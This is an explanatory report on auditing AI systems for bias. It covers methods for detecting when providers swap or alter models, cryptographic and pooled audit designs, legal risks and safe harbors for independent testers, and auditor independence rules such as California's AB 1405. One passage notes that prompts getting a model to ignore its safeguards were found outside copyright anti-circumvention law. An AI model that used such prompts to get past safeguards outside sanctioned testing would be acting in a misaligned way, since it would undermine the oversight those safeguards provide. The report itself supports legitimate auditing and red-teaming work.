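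In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. The researchers then tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Some services differed more from Meta's version than a different model would have. Quantization or a faulty setting could explain such differences, so the test didn't show that any host had acted dishonestly.

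Hosts choose their own settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. These honest differences make it harder for the tests to detect a company that routes only some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that an adapted version of the method from Gao and colleagues practically never detected a swap affecting 10% of requests once the test allowed for such settings. *API-TAIL*'s own method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers together, then counts the individual answers that remain very surprising.

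With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% swap in 13 of 16 settings, and a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. But it almost never detected one older version of the same model when the services used their default settings. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out most leading commercial models. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint and needs only the official service for comparison. It detected all 155 substitutions across 16 services and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged services.

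An auditor could use any of these methods that suits the model to compare an audit interface with the public app, but hidden instructions in the app could make the two differ even if the model is the same. If a company reroutes only questions about race or sex, a comparison based on Wikipedia paragraphs will miss it. The auditor should therefore send the audit's own questions to both the interface and the app.

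### Hiding which answers the auditor will use

Another defence is to stop the company from learning which answers the auditor checks. Godinot and colleagues designed an "oblivious" audit in which the company and the auditor first agree on a large pool of cases. The company runs its system on all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then picks a random subset and retrieves only those answers through private information retrieval, which encrypts the requests so that the company can't tell which answers the auditor has fetched. For a small database, each retrieval takes about a millisecond.

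The company now has to make the whole pool look fair. The table shows the calculated effect for a company that wants to hide half of its gap from an auditor with 50 canaries, assuming the company fails to recognise 80% of them.

| Data and groups | Answers to change, ordinary audit | Answers to change, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, oblivious audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
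| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by sex | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, by sex | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection depends on the share of answers the company changes, which rises less than the number changed. For COMPAS by race, the number quadruples from 39 of 1,389 to 156 of 2,778, so the share doubles. It rises because the company can't predict which cases the auditor will draw, so it removes the whole gap instead of half to be reasonably sure of passing. A company willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could still remove only half, and canaries would be no more likely to catch it than in an ordinary audit.

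The protocol also doesn't stop a company from running a fairer model on the entire pool. To detect this, the auditor still needs canaries for which it already knows the real product's answers. The company must also agree to take part or be legally required to.

### Pooling evidence from many auditors

A single auditor may have too few realistic cases, and medical records or job applications are often too sensitive to share. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets many organisations test a model with their own cases and share only four numbers: how many cases they submitted from each group, and how many from each group got a positive result. The summed counts give the same parity gap as a single audit of all the cases. The method assumes that the company can't recognise the queries, which is more plausible when they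 come from many organisations' own records.

When auditors pool their figures, one who secretly works for the company can invent numbers. To limit this, the auditors report in rounds and compare each participant's new figures with that participant's earlier ones. If the new figures are *S* standard deviations from what the earlier ones predict, with *S* capped at 8, they get a weight of 1/(1 + *S*)². A participant whose reports jump from half positive to all positive would soon reach the cap, which reduces the weight of the new figures to 1/81.

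The researchers tested the method on a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies, using 20 honest auditors and 1 to 19 dishonest ones. The dishonest auditors got an unfair model declared fair in 97% of audits without the safeguard and 3% with it. The rate with the safeguard rose to 9% when the true gap was about six points, just above the five-point tolerance.

The simulated cheats kept adjusting their figures to offset the honest reports, which made them easier to spot. A participant who told the same lie from the first round would keep almost full weight. The researchers argue that such a participant couldn't respond to what the others reported. But a company that knows its own gap could work out a suitable lie in advance.

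### Cryptographic proofs about the model

Cryptography can also let an auditor check that answers came from a particular model. The company publishes a fingerprint that commits it to one set of weights, then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the answers were correctly computed with those weights without revealing them.

A proof that covers only the audit doesn't show that customers get the same model. The company would also have to prove that the audited model produced its answers to customers, or at least a random sample of those answers. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 system that certifies fairness on the data a model receives in use, which comes closer to what auditors need.

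The other obstacle is computing time. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to generate a proof for one prediction by a small image model, and conclude that such methods scale too poorly for large language models. Conventional credit-scoring models are far smaller, so proofs are more practical for them. Auditors can instead use secure hardware to confirm which program is running, but they have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. All these methods need the company's cooperation.

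### Audits that have to survive updates

Even an honest company will eventually change its model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) examines when an audit can remain useful after such a change. In its setup, the company gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and names the class of models it may switch to. In a weak audit, the auditor estimates the current parity gap and finds one model in that class with nearly the same gap. In a strong audit, the auditor identifies every such model, which gives the company a list of approved replacements.

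They prove that a weak audit is possible only if the class has a finite "SP dimension", which measures how many different ways its models can divide people from two groups into yes and no. Divisions that have the same effect on the groups are counted once. For example, straight lines can divide three points on a plane in eight ways, but if two of the points belong to one group and the third to the other, only five of the eight count as different.

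The number of cases needed grows in proportion to the SP dimension and to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error in the gap. For a list of 1,000 possible models, an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 86,000 cases. That figure is a worst-case guarantee. In small experiments, 1,000 cases were enough to estimate the gap to within 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS data and 0.8 on student data.

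If the class of possible models is infinitely flexible (has infinite "VC dimension"), no number of cases is enough for either kind of audit. Real models have finitely many parameters, so this doesn't make audits impossible, but it is a good reason not to let a certification cover every future update. The company should say in advance what it might change.

An approved replacement keeps the parity gap roughly the same, but its error rates may differ. The guarantee also assumes that the people the model judges stay similar and that the company uses an approved model, so auditors still need to check the public product after each update.

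### Telling manipulation from ordinary change

Two people can get different answers because of chance, an update between their questions, or personalisation based on their location or past chats. Companies also run different versions for different customers, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) accepts that a company can have benign reasons for substituting one model for another, even when it doesn't disclose the change.

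Auditors can rule out many of these explanations through careful test design. They can send the same questions through the audit interface and through new ordinary accounts, from the same location, at the same time and in random order, so that an update or personalisation is unlikely to explain any difference. They can also repeat each question to measure chance variation. They should include control questions unrelated to group membership. If the two channels differ just as much on those, a general difference in settings is the more likely explanation. A difference is much more suspicious if it appears only on the fairness questions and the audit answers always make the company look better.

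Comparing two gaps takes more data than measuring one. Suppose the parity gap is 2 percentage points through the audit interface and 10 through ordinary accounts, with selection rates near 50% and 1,000 separate cases per group on each channel. The 8-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points. If the true gaps were equal, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Using the same cases on both channels usually reduces the number needed.

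Even a clear difference doesn't prove intent. Reuters could describe what Meta did in Japan because it had Meta's internal documents, which outside testers rarely see. Without such evidence, an auditor should report the size and direction of the difference and ask the company to explain it, but should not accuse the company of deception.

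## Legal protection for testing without the company's permission

Auditors who want to see what ordinary users get need accounts that the company can't trace to them, and opening those accounts often breaks the company's rules. For example, an American researcher might suspect that a job site's AI ranks women below equally qualified men. The researcher creates 200 profiles under invented names, runs a program that searches the site and records the rankings, and publishes a report that names the company.

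The company can close the testers' accounts and try to sue over their false profiles, automated searches or report. In the worst case, prosecutors could treat the work as hacking. American courts have narrowed these risks since 2020, but most formal protections cover people who look for security holes, not people who look for bias.

### Breaking the terms of service

A job site's terms of service may forbid false information and automated searches. AI companies also restrict what users can ask for. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent tests for most sensitive flaws. Several banned attempts to make a model produce hate speech, for example. A tester may need to make such attempts to learn whether a chatbot demeans some groups more readily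 than others.

A company can enforce its terms without going to court by closing a tester's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the artist's costs soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

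Researchers often need the same account for other work, so the threat of a ban leads some to choose tamer subjects or share their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues. They note that it excludes anyone the terms deterred from starting, so it probably understates the problem.

Suing for breach of contract is harder, because the company generally has to show that the breach caused it damage, and a few thousand slow searches cost a large job site almost nothing. Copyright law may also weaken the company's claim. In a 2024 case that X Corp., the owner of the social network X, brought against the data collector Bright Data, a federal court suggested that copyright law was the best way to settle disputes over unauthorised scraping (automated copying from websites). The law firm Skadden (2024) says that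 contract claims against scrapers could become harder to win if other courts agree. That would help testers defend against claims over copied pages, but not over the use of invented names.

### Computer-intrusion law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. If a website's terms determined who was authorised, a company could make almost any conduct a crime. The EFF, a digital rights group, points out that a tester who registered under a false first name would then commit a crime on any site with a real-name rule.

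Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, challenged this reading of the law in 2016. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and jobs on hiring websites, then check whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They would label every profile and job as fake so that real users didn't waste time on them. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. It therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the research.

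The ruling covers almost exactly what the researcher in the example wants to do, but the law firm ZwillGen (2020) notes that it doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia. It also doesn't stop companies from suing over violations of their terms.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. It left open whether written terms alone can put something off limits. A tester who looks only at pages open to every registered user is therefore fairly safe, but borrowing someone else's login is riskier.

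Companies can also bring civil claims under the CFAA, but they must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. According to *Van Buren*, the loss has to come from technological harm, such as corrupted files. X Corp. failed this test when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that reports on hateful content online. X Corp. alleged that CCDH had used another organisation's login to search X posts through Brandwatch, an analytics service. In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, Judge Breyer (2024) held that the cost of an internal investigation and lawyers' fees didn't count, because nobody had damaged any data and the servers belonged to Brandwatch.

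A tester can still cause technological harm by accident. Breyer cites cases in which scrapers slowed a website down or took up its server capacity. Keeping automated searches to a modest rate is therefore a legal precaution as well as a courtesy, and a sample of 200 profiles seldom requires a faster one.

A newer ruling may help researchers who give volunteers a tool to record what a site shows them. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over an AI agent that used Amazon's site on behalf of Perplexity's customers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an injunction against Perplexity because the company probably hadn't "accessed" Amazon's computers itself (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Researchers who rely on volunteers could similarly argue that the volunteers are the ones accessing the site. The ruling is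 less useful to researchers who run the accounts themselves. The court didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, and it left contract claims open. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the result might differ for a more autonomous agent.

### What prosecutors have promised

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, where the results serve mainly to promote security or safety. A biased ranking isn't obviously a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework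 to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

Another part of the same policy gives the researcher in the example some protection. When the department announced the policy, it listed conduct that isn't enough on its own for federal charges, including creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. This covers the researcher's profiles, but it offers less protection to someone who, for instance, gets past a technical barrier to find out how a lender's software scores people from different neighbourhoods.

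A charging policy is also weaker than a law. The government told the court in *Sandvig* that its guidance already discouraged prosecutions for violating terms of service. The court replied that non-binding guidance didn't remove a reasonable fear of prosecution, and a senior Justice Department official had testified that such a prosecution was not "impossible". The 2022 policy is more explicit. But a later administration can rewrite it, and it doesn't stop companies from suing.

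### Copyright law and technical barriers

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Companies can sue over a violation, and a wilful violation for profit can be a crime. Every three years the Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions. An existing exemption covers security research, and before the 2024 review researchers asked for another to let them investigate bias in generative AI. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in support of protecting AI research.

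The government refused the exemption in 2024, partly because it thought that testers seldom needed one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose authors sided with the researchers, reports that the Copyright Office found three common techniques to fall outside Section 1201:

- using prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around limits on how fast a user can send queries.

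This helps most chatbot tests, which rely on prompts and accounts. But these techniques may still break a company's terms, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is a separate risk.

The refusal left a gap in legal protection for anyone who has to break encryption. Suppose an employer's assessment app stores each applicant's score in an encrypted file on the applicant's phone. A researcher who decrypts the file to look for a security hole may qualify for the existing exemption, but one who decrypts it to see whether the app marks down applicants with a stammer probably doesn't. The difference in legal risk is hard to justify, since both researchers do the same thing to the same file. The next review is due in 2027.

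### Other people's data

The researcher's profiles are invented, but the site may rank them among real candidates, and the recording program will then copy the real candidates' names and careers. In Europe, the GDPR would require the researcher to have a lawful reason to hold this data and to keep it secure. American privacy laws vary by state. The safest approach is to store only the test profiles' positions in the ranking and discard everything else immediately.

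The tester's position is more awkward if a fault exposes somebody's private file. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws are unclear about what counts as a "data breach" that a company must report. A company that authorised the research in advance may be able to say that no breach took place, but one that did not has a reason to describe the tester as an intruder. Longpre and colleagues would require testers to stop at once, report the fault and delete all copies of the file. Before deleting it, a bias tester should record what went wrong without identifying anyone, because the evidence will otherwise be lost.

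### Suits over what a tester publishes

X Corp.'s contract claim against CCDH shows how a company can sue over a critical report without claiming that it is false. CCDH used a scraping tool to collect 9,615 public posts from ten accounts that the company had banned and later reinstated. In February 2023 it reported that these accounts would earn the company up to $19 million a year from advertising. Several advertisers paused their spending. X Corp. sued that July for breach of its ban on scraping and demanded at least tens of millions of dollars, but didn't sue for defamation.

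Judge Breyer dismissed the whole case in March 2024 and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He rejected the contract claim for two main reasons, both of which matter to other testers.

Ordinary contract law gives testers some protection, because a company can recover only losses that both sides could have foreseen when they made the contract. CCDH accepted Twitter's terms in 2019, before Elon Musk bought the company and restored banned accounts, so it couldn't have foreseen that scraping a few posts would cost Twitter millions in advertising.

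The other reason comes from the First Amendment. A company that seeks compensation for harm to its reputation from a publication has to meet the strict standards of defamation law, even if it calls its claim something else. X Corp. admitted that none of the losses it alleged would have occurred if CCDH had scraped the posts and told nobody. Breyer relied on an earlier case in which the supermarket chain Food Lion sued a television network over an undercover investigation of its food handling. The appeals court refused to compensate Food Lion for the sales it lost after the broadcast.

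Companies can sometimes recover costs that they would have had even if nothing had been published. In another case that Breyer discusses, anti-abortion activists secretly filmed staff at Planned Parenthood events, and Planned Parenthood recovered what it then spent on protecting its staff and conferences. A job site might argue that it had to pay to find and remove the 200 false profiles. Labelling the profiles as fake, as Wilson and Mislove planned, would weaken that argument, but it could also alert the company and change how the system treats the profiles.

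CCDH won early thanks to California's law against suits meant to silence critics, known as SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). The law lets a court throw out weak state-law claims before the expensive stages of a case. Not every state has a law this strong. X Corp. appealed, arguing that the judge wrongly treated its "vanilla" contract claim as defamation (MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024)). The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 30 September 2026 and has not yet ruled, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, wants the court to settle a point Breyer didn't decide, by holding that using terms of service to stop public-interest research violates public policy.

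The decision is encouraging for testers but remains unsettled until the appeals court rules. Even a weak suit can discourage research. The judge cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers that counted more than 100 changed, delayed or cancelled studies of X, and over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit.

### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI companies make two promises to good-faith testers. The first is a legal safe harbor, under which the company would agree not to sue, would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, and would waive any terms that forbid it. If somebody else sued the tester, the company would state publicly that the tester had acted in good faith.

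The second promise, a technical safe harbor, covers account bans. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, reinstate any it suspended by mistake, and offer a transparent appeal. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, testers would stay within the systems the company had listed, avoid disrupting them or harming users, and respect other people's privacy. They would report flaws promptly and give the company time, usually 90 days, to respond before publishing details. The protection would cover testing for any unwanted behaviour of the AI, including bias as well as security holes.

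A company can't promise immunity from prosecution. Asking an image generator for certain illegal pictures can be a crime even if the purpose is to test its safeguards, so Longpre and colleagues ask governments to protect such testing separately.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by adding "academic model safety research" to its own safe harbor, though the exact scope was unclear. Cohere, another AI company, allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its paid interface but made no explicit legal promise. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still did not describe any of the seven companies as offering comprehensive protection.

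### What companies have adopted since

HackerOne turned part of the idea into a standard text that companies can adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which it announced on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers if a third party sues. The safe harbor covers unintended outputs as well as attempts to get past a model's safeguards, so a test for biased answers should qualify.

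Companies must opt in to HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research, whereas its older one for security research is on by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't change which products a company has opened to testing, and it covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. An employer that rents applicant-screening software from a vendor therefore can't promise protection on the vendor's behalf, and a tester would need both the employer and the vendor to adopt the safe harbor.

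Other company policies remain narrower. IBM (2025) defines good-faith research as work on security flaws. Anthropic's disclosure policy, when CyberScoop reviewed it in January 2026, protected people who tested information systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and it required notice before publication. OpenAI's red-teaming network admitted only testers the company had selected. Neither arrangement suits a journalist who wants to compare a chatbot's advice under different names and publish without asking.

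The table compares the protections available or proposed in the United States.

| Protection | Whom it restrains | Does it cover tests for bias? | Does it prevent account bans? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Federal prosecutors | Yes for fictional profiles on hiring sites, uncertain for other methods | No |
| Copyright Office decision, 2024 | Nobody directly, but defendants can cite it in court | Yes for prompts, new accounts and fast queries, probably not for breaking encryption | No |
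| Legal safe harbor proposed by Longpre and colleagues | Companies that adopt it | Yes | No |
| Technical safe harbor proposed by Longpre and colleagues | Companies that adopt it | Yes | Mostly, with an appeal against mistakes |
| HackerOne's AI framework, 2026 | Companies that adopt it | Probably | Not expressly |

Congress has not filled the gaps. In November 2026 three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require the developers of the most advanced AI to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside checks. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions no protection for people who test systems without the company's permission. The members are still taking comments on the text, so they could add it.

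### Objections to safe harbors

Companies worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, not on who they say they are. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud has broken the law and the rules for testers, and gains nothing by calling it research. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine the facts afterwards, but less well for account bans, because a company may have to decide within minutes whether a stream of dangerous requests is a test.

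Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's user data. But if approved researchers send their queries through a special key, companies can manipulate the audit more easily. For bias tests, a quick and independent appeal after a ban is better. Most of these tests are ordinary requests under different names, which pose little danger, so companies could allow them without settling the harder argument about weapons or malware.

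Testers also worry about who decides whether they acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision, so a company embarrassed by a report could declare that its author had broken the rules. HackerOne says that a company shouldn't decide this alone, and that the two sides should look to common practice if they can't agree. This is an improvement, but HackerOne's guidance names no neutral party to settle disputes, so a serious one would still end up in court, where the company can afford to wait longer than the tester.

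Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. HackerOne's terms bar companies from removing protection retroactively, so a tester who has finished a study should be safe, but one halfway through a year-long study is less certain of protection for the remaining months. Only legislation would fully solve this. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI safety research should get the official support that security research already has. In the meantime, a voluntary promise still helps because a tester can show it to a university lawyer who would otherwise block the project.

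### Testing from Europe or Britain

Researchers in the European Union and Britain have some rights that a contract can't take away. A 2009 EU directive lets anyone entitled to use a copy of a program study and test how it works, even if the licence forbids it, and Britain has the same rule. This right helps with testing an assessment app on an applicant's phone, but not much with a chatbot or job site, which runs on the company's servers. EU law also lets research organisations copy material they can lawfully access in order to analyse it by computer, and British law allows this for non-commercial research. A contract can't override these copying rights either, but they don't permit researchers to use false profiles. The Digital Services Act provides a separate route to data, but only for very large platforms and search engines.

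A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish unauthorised access to computer systems only when someone gets past a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor, though national laws can be stricter. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, passed in 1990, covered unauthorised access even when no security measure was bypassed, and it included no defence for good-faith research. A British tester therefore has more reason to get written permission, even for a test that doesn't bypass a security measure.

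Testers also risk being sued over what they publish. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to let courts dismiss clearly unfounded suits against public participation early, but only in cases with a cross-border element. Britain's 2023 equivalent covers only speech about economic crime. However, English defamation law requires a business to show serious financial loss and provides a defence for publication in the public interest.

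An American tester can also be sued under foreign law. X Corp. is suing Media Matters, an American media watchdog, for defamation in Ireland. A California judge had blocked the Irish case, but in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona (2025), in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). A tester whose report will reach readers abroad should take advice on foreign law before publishing, and object early if a company sues there.

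## Who pays the auditor and who may be one

Testers who work without a company's permission have to find their own funding. A hired auditor is paid by the company, which can hire someone else the next year.

### Why a hired auditor may be lenient

The argument that hired auditors go easy on their clients has four premises:

- The company chooses the auditor and can replace it.
- The company wants a favourable report, because a bad one can cost it customers or attract a regulator.
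- The auditor needs the fee and may hope for other work from the same client.
- People who rely on the report can't easily tell a lenient one from an accurate one.

If all four conditions hold, lenient auditors keep their clients and strict ones lose them. This can happen without bribery, since an auditor might accept a narrow scope or give the company the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result. Even if every auditor were honest, companies would still prefer those whose methods found fewer problems.

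The usual reply is that an auditor lives by its reputation. A report is worth little if nobody believes it, and a firm caught flattering one client may lose all the others. Both sides of the argument fit into one inequality. A soft report pays the auditor if

*r* × *V* > *q* × *L*

where *r* is how much the soft report raises the chance of keeping the client, *V* is what the client is worth, *q* is the chance that somebody exposes the report, and *L* is what exposure would cost. Suppose a soft report raises the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points and the client is worth $1 million in future profit. The expected gain is $300,000. If exposure would cost $10 million but has only a 2% chance of happening, the expected loss is $200,000, so the soft report pays. At a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $1 million and it doesn't.

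Reputation can keep auditors honest, but only if they have a lot to lose and are likely to be found out. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and about $27 million more for other work there. Enron's accounts turned out to be false. The risk of losing its whole business had not been enough to keep Andersen honest, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

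Errors that affect particular groups are especially unlikely to come to light on their own. For example, a suitable applicant whom a hiring screen rejects gets the same email as every other rejected applicant, so the email doesn't reveal the mistake. An auditor's reputation also matters most to companies that want to convince sceptical readers. A company that buys an audit only because the law requires one can hire the cheapest auditor whose signature is acceptable.

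### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this question comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly reports from outside auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. One group kept the old system. In the other, they made several changes at once:

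- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of about a fifth of the readings, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors according to the accuracy of their readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gas, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The improvement also appeared among auditors who worked under both systems, so it came from the change in incentives and not from better auditors.

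Plants in the reformed group then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, a modest reduction compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

The reforms fit the inequality well. An auditor assigned at random can't win a renewal with a lenient report, so *r* falls to about zero, and back-checks raise *q*. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central fee might not get the same results.

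### What carries over to AI

Central payment is the easiest part to copy. Random assignment is harder because it needs a large enough pool of competent auditors. Many statisticians could check a hiring screen for gaps between groups, but few organisations can test the most advanced AI, and some of those already work for its developers. Whoever assigns the audits could still choose at random from the qualified auditors with no conflict of interest.

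Back-checks are harder for AI systems than they were in Gujarat, where a technician could return to the same chimney and compare the new reading with a numerical limit. An AI system may change between two visits, and often nobody has agreed on a limit. Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft of a federal bill that the two members of Congress published in June 2026, would have auditors judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about that, so a second audit that contradicted the first wouldn't show that the first auditor had been lenient.

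A second auditor can check a decision system's error rates, much as one can check chimney readings. For example, if an employer keeps its logs and the right answers, the second auditor should get the same false negative rate for older applicants as the first. If a regulator re-checks a random fifth of all audits, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that it re-checks at least one of an auditor's five falsified reports.

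An auditor can produce a flattering result without falsifying anything, by testing too few people, merging groups or accepting biased labels. A second auditor who repeated the calculation would get the same result. Regulators could prevent much of this by specifying the groups, the minimum sample and the source of the labels in advance. They could also have the second auditor start again from the raw records, which would catch more of these problems but cost more.

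### California's rules for auditors

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as experts.

The final text of AB 1405, available in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model" and is needed to comply with state law. For a hiring screen, such an audit might assess the employer's procedure for monitoring bias. The state must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering.

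Registered auditors may not audit a company if they have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not assess their own work, such as a control they designed for the company. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

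People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the audited company until their part in the audit is over, but they may then start immediately. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months, which would have better protected against auditors softening a report in the hope of a job offer. But a long wait could discourage specialists from becoming auditors when AI companies are competing to hire them.

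The law states that reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. A company can therefore still choose and pay its auditor, which is the main reason given for expecting auditors to be lenient. Licensed accountants and accounting firms can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the new ones.

Under AB 1405, an auditing firm also can't stop its employees from reporting suspected violations by the firm to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the registry's complaints page, or punish them for doing so. This would protect an analyst who reported that a manager had rewritten a finding to please a client, but not one who revealed that the client's hiring screen was biased, if the audit had followed the rules.

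The state can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer a case to the Attorney General. The law doesn't provide for routine back-checks, so enforcement depends largely on complaints. The auditor's own staff are best placed to notice a lenient audit, which makes protecting them important.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the companion law. By 1 January 2028, the state must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. IVOs may charge market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. When choosing IVOs, the state must consider whether they are operationally and managerially independent of the companies they assess. IVOs must also report each year any changes in funding that affect their independence.

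No company has to hire an IVO, but an early version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have rewarded those that did. If somebody sued a developer over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed, unless shown otherwise, that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. That was a sensible change, because the presumption would have made a certificate from a lenient auditor much more valuable.

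Virginia approved a bill on a framework for independent verification organisations in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). That was before California's governor signed the bill whose framework Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the first in the nation.

### Would an unpaid academic audit count?

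AB 1405 has no exemption for research, journalism or unpaid work. Its ban applies to anyone who "conducts" a covered audit, so whether an academic has to register depends on what the audit examines and who it is for.

Suppose a researcher asks a public chatbot for salary advice under different names and publishes the differences. This is almost certainly not a covered audit, because it tests the chatbot's answers and not the company's internal controls. A company could argue that its bias filter is a system "implemented" to comply with state law, so that testing the filter is a covered audit, but the rest of the act is written for a much closer relationship between auditor and company. For example, the auditor has to give the company a report on whether it followed its own safety procedures.

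The researcher also isn't an "AI auditor" under the act, which defines the term as someone who assesses AI "on behalf of a third party". An academic who chooses the project isn't acting on anyone's behalf. The ban covers any "person", but only AI auditors can register. On a literal reading, an academic who independently assessed a company's internal controls from leaked documents might need a registration that the act doesn't let academics get. A court would probably avoid that result by applying the ban only to AI auditors.

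A university team would probably have to register, however, if an employer invited it to check, free of charge, whether the employer's bias controls meet California's requirements, because the team would be examining internal controls for somebody else. SB 813 lists academic institutions and nonprofits among AI auditors, while AB 1405 mentions only a person, partnership or corporation. A lawyer could therefore argue that the legislature left universities out of AB 1405 deliberately, although many universities are corporations.

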